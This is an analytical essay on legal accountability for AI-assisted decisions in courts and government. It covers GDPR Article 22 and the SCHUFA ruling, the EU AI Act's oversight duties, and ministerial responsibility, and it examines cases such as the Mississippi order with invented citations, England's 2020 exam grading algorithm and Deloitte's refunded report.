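Bans on delegating decisions to AI also have to define what counts as delegation. India's Supreme Court published draft regulations in June 2026 that define it by task. Courts could use AI for transcription, translation, case management and research, but not to assess a defendant's risk when deciding bail or to assess a witness's credibility. Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, prefers a gradual scale. In a speech summarised in the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), he argued that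 the case for using AI is strongest for acquiring information, weaker for analysing the material or proposing an outcome, and weakest for formulating the judge's reasons.

The Indian rule is easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a court has a bail tool. It would also stop a court from using a risk score that predicted better than its judges, if somebody built one. Chandrachud accepts this because he thinks a probability score should never determine a person's liberty. Menon's scale fits the way judges work, but a judge can move along it without noticing, asking first for a timeline, then for the weak points in the defence, and then for a paragraph explaining why the defence fails.

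Menon also warned of "hidden institutional delegation", which could happen without any judge breaking a rule. If a court uses the time saved by AI summaries to schedule more hearings, a judge who still wants to read every file will no longer have time to. She is still fully accountable for each ruling she signs, but the person who set the timetable has in effect decided how much she will rely on an LLM for it.

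### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, and when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

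The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule easily by having an employee click "approve" at the end. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in December 2023 in case C-634/21, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that only the bank had made a decision about her. The Court saw that this would leave her without protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would owe her nothing under Article 22. The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer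 loan application.

The judgment sets no percentage for "draws strongly", and the obvious measure can mislead. Suppose two benefits offices each receive 100 applications that an outside company's system has flagged as probable fraud, and that officers in both refuse 95. Each office also hides the flag on another 100 similar applications:

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when officers see the flag | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
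| Refused when officers do not see it | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Extra refusals with the flag | 5 | 65 |

In the first office, most of the flagged applications lack documents that any officer would ask for, so the flag changes little. In the second, the flag accounts for about two-thirds of the refusals, so only that office relies heavily on it in the ordinary sense. But the SCHUFA finding concerned how often refusal followed a poor score. That rate would be 95 per cent in both offices, so a claimant might win against either. An office that wants to defend itself should hide the flag on a random sample of files, as Dane County did with its bail score. The claimant can't run that experiment, so it would be fair to expect the office to produce the result.

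If the flag counts as a decision, the company and the office need one of the three exceptions in Article 22. For a public benefit, this is usually a law that authorises the system and sets safeguards. A government can still automate benefits by passing such a law, but this requires parliament to authorise the system openly.

Many offices build their own system, which leaves no outside company to hold responsible. It then matters whether the officer has a real part in the decision. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. An officer who can accept a flag with one click but must write a two-page justification to reject it has that authority only formally. To find out whether officers really review flagged files,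 a manager could learn more from how long they spend on them than from their job descriptions.

Criminal cases mostly come under a separate EU directive on data protection in law enforcement, which also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a score like the one in Dane County would probably not count as the decision, because judges there rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail. A judge who signs 98 of every 100 rulings drafted by an LLM would be harder to defend. But SCHUFA concerned a probability calculated from personal data, and it does not settle whether a draft ruling could count as the decision. The GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising courts acting judicially, so a litigant would normally have to raise the point on appeal.

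Britain has since moved away from the EU's version. The test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". The Act allows more automated decisions than Article 22, provided people can learn of the decision, comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. Limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

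Article 22 asks whether a person took part in the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act asks whether she was in a position to do it well. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
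- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must in turn assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 names a relevant psychological error, over-reliance on AI output, but making overseers aware of it is a weak remedy. Most of the junior lawyers in Englich's dice experiment called the sentencing demand irrelevant, yet it still influenced the sentences they chose. A developer could comply with this part of Article 14 by displaying a warning about over-reliance, which would have the same weakness as the COMPAS warnings in Wisconsin. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers have to catch. A court that wants a minimum has to put it in the contract and plant errors to test whether overseers meet it.

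Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. It also lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and some tools that help the police assess the risk of offending. It does not cover purely administrative court work, such as removing names from published rulings.

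Article 6 exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment that a person then makes. The supplier of an AI timeline could argue that it only prepares for the judge's own reading. A court should be slow to accept that argument, because a timeline that leaves out one letter can change who wins. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so most fraud flags probably don't qualify.

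General chatbots raise another difficulty, because whether Annex III applies depends on the use the developer intends, and OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a judge's research assistant. If a court officially adopts a general system for that purpose, then under Article 25 it may take over the developer's duties. If a judge uses the chatbot privately on her own phone, the Act is unlikely to make any difference.

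None of these duties applies yet, because the EU has postponed Articles 14 and 26 to December 2027. Until then, oversight of a court's AI system in the EU depends mainly on national rules, data protection law and whatever the court has agreed with its supplier.

Even then, Article 14 won't cover most AI-generated scenarios and forecasts for policymaking, because Annex III mainly covers systems that affect identifiable people. A ministry can use an LLM to forecast a court backlog, write scenarios about closing a ferry route, simulate residents' opinions or summarise a consultation without having to comply with Article 14. The Act excludes purely military uses, so it doesn't cover a defence ministry's war games.

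Oddly, this means an official who uses AI to assess one family's claim for housing benefit will have to meet detailed duties, while a minister who relies on an AI forecast to cut the same benefit for everyone will not. The best defence of the difference is that a family can't vote out an official, whereas a minister has to justify a policy change in parliament and the public can vote out her government.

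### Ministers who answer for their departments

In Britain a minister is answerable to parliament for what her department does, including decisions she has never seen. The Court of Appeal explained how this works in *Carltona*, a 1943 case. An official had requisitioned a company's food factory during the war under powers that belonged to a minister, and the company objected that the minister had not considered the matter himself. The court held that an official's decision counts in law as the minister's own, because ministers have far too much work to decide everything in person.

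Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the UK civil service, said in a November 2026 lecture that civil servants have no legal personality separate from the minister's, and that this is still the core principle under which the service operates (Romeo 2026, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*). It follows that if an official uses an LLM to prepare a decision and then makes it, the decision is the minister's, just as if the official had used a calculator. The minister can't tell parliament that the LLM or the official was responsible instead.

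In *Carltona*, Lord Greene also said that a minister who entrusted an important matter to an official too junior to handle it would have to answer to parliament for that choice. A minister who lets an office chatbot estimate the effects of a national reform has made a similar choice. A select committee can ask her why she thought the tool was good enough, even if its forecast turned out to be right.

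The law is less clear when no official makes the decision. *Carltona* assumes that the decision-maker is a person who works for the minister and answers to him. Parliament can authorise automated decisions by statute. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, allows a computer to make benefit decisions that belong to the secretary of state, provided an official is responsible for its operation. A person therefore remains accountable, but for running the computer rather than for considering the claim.

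Requiring a human decision can also hurt the citizen. In the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018), a tax official used a computer template to produce a letter telling a taxpayer that a lump sum would settle his debt, including the interest. The tax office later claimed the interest anyway. Most of the judges sided with the office because, in their view, the official had never made up his mind to waive the interest, so there was no decision to hold the office to. A rule meant to stop machines from deciding had let a public body disregard its own letter. Legislators can avoid this by requiring institutions to honour what their systems tell people, whether or not an official considered it.

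Political responsibility covers uses that Annex III does not, but parliament can hold a minister to account only if it finds out what she relied on. A committee that doesn't know an LLM wrote the scenarios will ask about the policy but not about the scenarios that were discarded. If the minister closes the ferry because of a three-year forecast, she may also have left her post before anyone can check it. Her successor then has to answer for her decision using whatever the file contains. A minister with a secure majority may also give a poor answer and keep her job, although the embarrassment still counts as a possible consequence in Bovens's sense.

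### The objection that oversight protects the tool

Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some limit fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require the human role to be meaningful. Green concludes that people are generally unable to supervise algorithms in the way the policies expect. He also concludes that the policies make a tool look supervised, which helps governments adopt flawed or controversial tools and avoid answering for them.

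The second claim is more damaging. A ministry might refuse to buy a fraud system if the supplier admitted that it was wrong about a quarter of the people it flagged. If the supplier added that a trained officer reviews every flag, the ministry might buy it, and any errors the officer missed would then look like her fault. *State v. Loomis* fits this account, since the Wisconsin court accepted a secret formula partly because judges would exercise their own judgement.

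The officer can then take the blame for the system's failures. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist of technology, argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect it much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, by absorbing the blame for failures over which the operator had little control. One of its cases is the 2009 crash of an Air France flight into the Atlantic. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that years of automated flight had left them badly prepared for. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the design that had put them in that position.

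A benefits officer with 100 flagged files to clear in a day risks becoming a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. So do the staff in Los Angeles who have about four minutes for each default judgment. A judge is a weaker example because she has secure tenure, can usually decline to use the tool, and accepted the duty to decide when she took the job. If she signs a ruling she has not checked, taking the blame seems to protect nobody except a supplier who told her to check. Her clerks and interns are more exposed because they have the least power over deadlines and often the most contact with the software.

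Green's first claim is too broad to hold for all tools. The meal experiment, in which people missed most of the AI's errors, supports it, but the law students in the Los Angeles study corrected most of the Default Assistant's mistakes. People can evidently supervise some systems under some conditions, such as when the source page is one click away. An office can test whether people can supervise a particular system before relying on them to do so.

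His second claim still holds, because few offices run such a test. Green wants governments to stop treating a human reviewer as a sufficient reason to adopt a tool. He does not propose removing the oversight duty. Removing it would not help the people affected, since they would face the same flawed tool with nobody able to overrule it.

### Proof, institutional duties and supplier liability

Green would instead require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the agency's case. Socol de la Osa and Remolina (2024), in *Artificial intelligence at the bench*, propose something similar for generative AI in courts. Their framework includes assessing each system's capabilities before deployment, using trusted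 datasets, allocating responsibility clearly and auditing repeatedly afterwards. They also suggest giving litigants rights to information and consent.

Showing that a tool rarely makes serious errors takes more cases than a court might expect. Suppose a tool makes no serious error in 300 closed files. A tool that fails in 1 per cent of files would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing that test (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the court can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is much lower. With 30,000 requests a year, as in Los Angeles, a 1 per cent rate would mean 300 serious errors. To rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, the court would need about 3,000 files without a serious error. When the supplier replaces the underlying model, the result no longer applies, and staff have to repeat at least part of the test.

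Critics of requiring proof that a tool works before it is used can fairly reply that nobody demands such proof of human staff. The Los Angeles court had not acted on any of the major defects that the researchers found in a sample of its requests. A rule that kept out every tool until it was nearly perfect would let such failures continue. It would make more sense to compare the tool and its reviewers with the office's current performance, and to demand stronger proof where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty or home.

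Some judiciaries have begun to give duties to the institution. Legal Cheek reports that in England and Wales, all oversight of the development, piloting and deployment of AI tools will go through a steering group under the lead judge for AI, and that judges can take concerns to it. India's draft regulations propose a register of every AI tool that courts use and a database of incidents. Chandrachud wants independent audits, training for district judges and a way for litigants to challenge AI errors such as mistranslations.

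Such bodies can notice problems that an individual judge can't, such as the same tool dropping evidence in twelve different courtrooms. They can also limit workloads. They have to stay out of the merits of individual cases, because judges are independent of their own administrators as well as of the government. Even choosing a tool comes close to interfering in cases, since a system that always summarises the prosecution's evidence first may influence hundreds of rulings. If the institution alone is responsible, Bovens's problem of many hands returns, because everyone on the committee can blame the others. The American guidance suggests a way to avoid this by holding both the user and the person who approved the tool accountable. A court can go further and publish the approver's name.

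Making suppliers pay for harm would put some of the cost on the company that knows most about how a system fails and can do most to fix it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes part of the way. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and someone harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. A family that wrongly loses a benefit, or a tenant who loses a case because an LLM overlooked a postmark, would usually get nothing from the supplier. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

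Suppliers object that they never see the case and can't stop a judge from using a tool carelessly, which is a good reason not to make them liable for every bad ruling. They should still answer for false claims about accuracy and for updating a model without telling the court. Until the law goes further, the court can use its contract to require the supplier to state an error rate for each task, let the court check that rate on closed files, and give notice before changing the model. If a version turns out to have skipped pages in 2 per cent of files, somebody has to recheck every ruling that relied on it, and the contract can make the supplier pay for that work.

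## Answering for a decision that went wrong

When a decision is based on a bad AI output, somebody has to correct the error, explain how it happened and bear the consequences. In the cases known so far, the same person has seldom done all three.

### The Mississippi order

In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students and parents sued, arguing that the law was too vague and violated their right to free speech. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law for a short time while the court prepares to hear both sides.

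Much of the order was invented. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the errors. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association. It quoted the law as banning "critical race theory", a phrase the law does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. It also stated that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law, though nobody had given the court evidence of this.

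The state's lawyers reported the errors on 22 July. The court then replaced the order on the public file with a corrected version backdated to 20 July and gave no explanation (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The state asked Wingate to restore the original and address the inaccuracies. On 1 August he refused, attributing the problems to "clerical errors" (ABA Journal, *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*). Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked parts of the law until the end of the case.

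Wingate gave a senator a fuller explanation in October. Grassley (2025), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent him a list of the inaccuracies on 6 October and asked what part AI had played. Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October through the director of the federal courts' Administrative Office. He wrote that his clerk had used Perplexity only to pull together public information about the case, and he blamed the release of the unreviewed draft on "a lapse in human oversight". He said he had removed the original because people without lawyers might cite it, and that the clerk's office was keeping a copy.

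Wingate said he used "clerical" to mean a failure to confirm information, not an error in legal reasoning. His letter contains a better example of a clerical error, as it twice gives the case number as 21-cv-417 instead of 25-cv-417. The false statement about the three universities was more serious because plaintiffs seeking a temporary restraining order must show imminent harm, and cancelled programmes would have been evidence of it.

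The letter also does not explain one error. If the first order was an unreviewed draft, the corrected order should have been the reviewed version, yet it still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. Either nobody checked the corrected order's citations or the check failed. Robinson reports that the news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025, three months before Wingate wrote to the senator.

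Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff print each cited case from a legal database and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases would have exposed *Cousins* but not the four missing witnesses, so the second clerk also has to compare each draft with the case file.

### What the appeal court found

The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, and asked for a new judge, partly because of the AI errors (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). At the hearing on 31 August 2026, one of the appeal judges asked whether they could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). That question is hard to answer without a record of what Wingate thought before he read the clerk's draft.

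On 22 October, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the court vacated (cancelled) the injunction and sent the case back for a different judge to hear. In the opening of the opinion, reprinted in the conservative blog Hot Air's post *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), Judge Jerry Smith calls the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least".

Separately from his findings about the law, Smith found that the original order contained false parties, quotations, declarations and events, that Wingate had replaced it without explanation, and that the preliminary injunction incorporated the corrected order, including *Cousins*. Smith did not investigate how the errors arose and relied on Wingate's account of the clerk and Perplexity. That account does not cover the *Cousins* citation, which looks like another hallucination, though nobody has publicly explained where it came from.

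The legal findings concern the test in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. Plaintiffs who want a court to block every use of a law on First Amendment free-speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The judge first has to work out everything the law covers, then compare the two groups. If teachers identify five lessons that the state could not lawfully ban, for example, the judge still has to weigh them against the law's other uses, such as stopping a university from favouring one race in hiring.

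Wingate did not make that comparison. *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026) reports that he called the test a "supposed" formality and thought the plaintiffs had met it by naming programmes and books that were "arguably on the chopping block". Smith held that this assumed the plaintiffs were right. Failing to make the comparison would probably have been enough to overturn the injunction even if Wingate had written every word himself and every citation had been real.

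The invented content mattered more to the choice of judge. Appeal courts often reverse weak legal reasoning and return the case to the judge who wrote it. Smith applied the Fifth Circuit's two tests for reassignment and found that both were met. Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reproduces his reasons. Wingate had deleted the false facts without explaining why the order should still stand, which suggested that he would struggle to set his earlier view aside. Embarrassment might also tempt him to prove that he had been right. Smith concluded that sending the case back to Wingate would damage public respect for the courts, and that this outweighed the extra work for a new judge.

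Smith also wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. But if Perplexity produced the bad reasoning, that reasoning is poor evidence of what Wingate wanted. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined Smith's full opinion, while the third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the last paragraph, which cancelled the injunction and reassigned the case. The panel was therefore unanimous only on the outcome, although Stieber describes it as unanimous.

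The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but it narrowed the law's reach by stating that schools may still discuss Martin Luther King and the civil rights movement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). Some reports said the state could enforce the law immediately, but a lawyer for the plaintiffs told the Associated Press that it would take effect only seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing, or after the court refused one.

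Wingate kept his post, and the panel imposed no sanction. He said the clerk faced "appropriate action" but did not describe it. The parties to the case suffered more from the mistake. Because of a defective order, the state could not enforce parts of its law for more than a year. The plaintiffs had not invented anything in the order, but they lost their injunction and have to argue for a new one before another judge.

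### Three other courts

Judges elsewhere have had to account for similar errors. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, describes one in Oklahoma, and Nzimande's *Judges under AI scrutiny* describes one in Johannesburg.

| Court | Who made the error | Who explained it, and to whom | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | A clerk using Perplexity, and a judge whose chambers issued the draft unreviewed | The judge, to a senator | The judge lost the case |
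| New Jersey | An intern using ChatGPT against the judge's rules | The judge, to the same senator | The judge withdrew the ruling |
| Oklahoma | A judge using ChatGPT | The judge, to a state investigator | An investigation, with no result reported by 4 December 2026 |
| Johannesburg | An acting judge, by unknown means | Nobody yet | A referral to the lawyers' regulator |

In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew a ruling in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after the company's lawyers pointed out false quotations. In an explanation quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Neals said the intern had broken both his policy and the law school's. He and Wingate each told the senator that a junior had used the AI tool, but neither publicly named the junior. The judges therefore took the public criticism themselves, unlike the operators who are blamed when an automated system fails.

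The Oklahoma judge told the Oklahoma State Bureau of Investigation that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases. Because he both used the tool and signed the order, he had no junior to blame, and an investigator has little difficulty telling who did what.

A court that suspects a judge used AI but can't prove it can refer the judge to a professional regulator, as happened in the Johannesburg case. Acting Judge Themba Khaba had decided a dispute between separated parents over custody and schooling. Three judges upheld his decision on appeal, but one of them, Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately that at least 11 of his citations were fictitious or materially inaccurate. Some paired a real case name with the wrong reference or a real reference with the wrong quotation, and one case, *Lubbe v Volkswagen SA*, did not exist. She thought the pattern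 was consistent with AI but made no finding, because Khaba had not yet had a chance to explain. She referred him to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers.

Opperman was right not to wait for proof of AI use. A judge who cites a case without reading it has failed in the same way whether the citation came from ChatGPT, a lawyer's brief or a faulty memory. The cause still matters for preventing the next error, because a court that wrongly blames AI may restrict a tool that wasn't involved and fail to fix the real cause.

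According to Nzimande, a judgment decides the case and also becomes law that other courts read and rely on. This is a reply to people who might call the referral excessive because the decision about the child was correct and neither parent lost anything through the false citations. The strength of the reply depends on the ruling. An invented precedent in a published judgment on a disputed point could mislead many later courts, while one in an unpublished order about school fees would do less harm. In either case, the parents are entitled to reasons that somebody has checked.

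### England's exam grades

Government failures usually involve more people. In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to arrange calculated grades and, as far as possible, to keep their distribution close to that of earlier years.

Ofqual used a statistical model, not an LLM. For most classes, the model started with the school's grades in that subject from the previous three years and adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades in the order teachers had ranked the class. If one pupil in twenty usually failed history at a school, the lowest-ranked pupil in a class of twenty might fail even if her teacher had expected a C. The smallest classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools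 because they tend to have more small classes.

When A-level pupils received their results on 13 August, about 39 per cent of the grades were lower than their teachers had estimated. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual let every pupil take the teacher's grade if it was higher. This repaired the harm to those pupils, but universities had already filled many places. The share of top grades also rose from about a quarter to about 38 per cent.

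Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior official in the education department, would leave because the prime minister, Boris Johnson, wanted new official leadership. Johnson told a group of pupils the same day that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their grades. Williamson apologised and kept his job until September 2021.

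Collier's organisation had designed the model, so she had a real share of the responsibility. But the model did much of what Williamson had asked for. Teachers' estimates were well above the results of earlier years, and any method that kept the distribution stable would have had to lower many of them. The minister had made the value choice about how much unfairness to individual pupils the country should accept to keep standards stable. That September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the regulator had first recommended holding exams with social distancing.

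Williamson answered to parliament in that he had to explain himself and might have lost his post, but officials suffered the consequences. It is difficult to say how much each of them deserved, because Ofqual is formally independent of the minister but was working under his direction.

### The Deloitte refund

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that do not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment.

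Deloitte produced a corrected version, which the department published in October. In it, the firm disclosed that it had used an LLM, GPT-4o. The reference list had shrunk from 141 sources to 127. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

The corrections did not reassure Rudge. Where the first version had cited one false source, the new one cited several real ones, which he took as a sign that the original claim had not rested on any particular evidence. If he is right, the new references gave readers real sources to look up but did not fix the underlying problem, which was that somebody had reached a conclusion without a source.

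Deloitte's partial refund compensated the department, as a buyer, for poor work. It did not penalise the department for accepting and publishing the report without noticing the false references. Jobseekers received nothing. The report did not decide any of their cases, but it was meant to assure the public that the system penalising them worked properly.

### Correction and appeal

A correction is usually the quickest remedy, but somebody has to notice the error first. In Mississippi and New Jersey, the opposing lawyers knew how to look for errors and had an incentive to do so. The Volokh Conspiracy advises litigants to check any ruling against them for hallucinations, because checking costs less than an appeal. The winner has no such incentive to check, and someone without a lawyer may not know how.

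A correction can also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The appeal judges could read Wingate's original order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, which Smith called "lucky". Wingate could have left the order on file with a notice across the first page, which would have addressed his reasonable worry that people might cite the defective version. A court that corrects an order should list what it changed and state whether the result still stands without the deleted material. The Administrative Office told the senator that it does not systematically track such incidents nationally, so the number of rulings American judges have withdrawn is unknown.

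An appeal can change the result when the judge will not, but only for people who can afford to bring one. In Mississippi, it took about 14 months. In the Los Angeles debt cases, most defendants never respond to the original claim, so few will appeal against an error in the judgment. Appeal courts also examine the decision more than how the judge reached it. In Johannesburg, the parents' appeal did not change the order, and the false citations would have had no consequence if Opperman had not written separately.

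### Reassignment, discipline and inquiry

Reassigning a case prevents a judge who may want to defend the first decision from making the next one. It does not establish whether that judge behaved badly, and he keeps his other cases. If a court finds invented content in one order, its chief judge could have staff check the citations in a sample of other orders from the same chambers. This would take a few days and show whether the error was isolated.

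Judicial discipline deals with a judge's conduct. In the US federal courts, anyone can file a complaint, but the chief judge of the circuit must normally dismiss it if it concerns only whether a ruling was right. The courts can reprimand a judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases, but only Congress can remove a judge, by impeachment. These limits protect judges from losing their jobs over unpopular rulings. Careless use of AI is hard to classify because a false citation is part of the ruling, while the failure to check it is conduct.

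South Africa has a different gap. Opperman noted that the Judicial Service Commission can discipline permanent judges but not acting judges, who sit temporarily. The Legal Practice Council can investigate Khaba as a lawyer, but it mainly deals with how lawyers treat clients and courts, and has less reason to know how a judge should check a draft. Nzimande wants parliament to close the gap by law. A simpler partial remedy would be to make acting judges accept the commission's authority as a condition of appointment, if the law allows it.

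An inquiry can cover questions that an appeal can't. Wingate refused to explain himself to the parties in August, then told Senator Grassley in October which tool the clerk had used and which checks the chambers had skipped. Grassley had asked how the order came about, which is safer for a politician to ask a judge than whether the order was right. Judges might still feel pressure if they expect senators to take up only the rulings their party dislikes. An independent judicial body would avoid that problem by asking the same questions after every withdrawn ruling.

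### Repayment and judicial immunity

The Australian department could recover money because it had a contract. Someone harmed by a bad ruling usually can't recover money from the judge, because judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial decisions. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed no lawyer for the girl, and doctors told her they were removing her appendix. When she learned the truth and sued, the US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune because he had been acting as a judge and had not clearly lacked all authority over such requests.

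If immunity covers that decision, it covers an order that cites an invented precedent. American courts have also extended immunity to law clerks who help judges decide cases. Immunity does not protect a judge from an appeal, discipline or a criminal charge.

The argument for judicial immunity is that every trial has a loser, and a judge whom any loser could sue might favour whichever side was rich enough to sue. One could object that immunity exists to protect a judge's independent judgement, and that an order no judge has checked contains very little of it. But to make an exception for unchecked orders, a court would have to find out how closely the judge had read each draft, and losing litigants would demand the same inquiry in ordinary cases.

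The state could pay instead, leaving the judge immune. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Köbler* (2003) that a member state can owe compensation if its highest court manifestly breaks EU law. A narrower scheme would suit AI errors. A court that withdraws a ruling because it contains invented material could refund both sides' fees and pay the reasonable cost of the extra legal work. The parties would have to prove only that the material was false, not that anyone was careless.

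### Errors that nobody can look up

Nearly all these errors came to light because they contained a name or a quotation that somebody could look up. A draft that cites only real cases but leaves out the tenant's strongest argument will rarely make the news. Invented citations may therefore just be the easiest AI mistakes to find in decisions, rather than the most common or most harmful.

The English exam grades were an exception because teachers had also estimated every grade, and their estimates differed from the algorithm's in hundreds of thousands of cases. This made the failure obvious, even though no pupil could prove that her own grade was wrong when the exam had never taken place. If a department keeps an independent estimate alongside the AI's output, later reviewers can make a similar comparison, though a disagreement does not show which estimate was wrong.

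A written scenario is harder to fault. Suppose a minister closes a public ferry after reading an LLM's scenario in which a private company starts a boat service within a year, and no company does. A parliamentary committee can't call the scenario false. But if the department kept a decision record, the committee can check whether the scenario's starting facts were true at the time, whether a company could have got a licence in time, and whether the analyst discarded a version in which no company started a service.

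If the department also had a forecast, the committee can learn a little from the outcome. Suppose the system gave a 20 per cent chance that no company would come. Suppose also that, before the closure, the committee would have seen a 10 per cent chance that the system was badly wrong and the true figure was 60 per cent. Once no company comes, the chance that the system was badly wrong rises to (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25 per cent. The forecast was still probably sound, so it would be unfair to punish the analyst on that evidence.

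A body that sees many decisions can learn much more. If an audit office collects ten unrelated forecasts that each gave an event a 20 per cent chance, and six of the events happen, something is almost certainly wrong, because accurate forecasts would produce six or more only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Scenarios have no probabilities to score, but the office could count how often at least one of the scenarios prepared for a decision included the main event that followed. If none did in eight decisions out of ten, the department would have good reason to change how it writes scenarios.

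This takes years, but the committee can question the minister who closed the ferry while she is still in office. It can ask why she gave so much weight to one story about a private boat and what she planned to do if the boat never came. It can judge her answers whether or not the boat comes.
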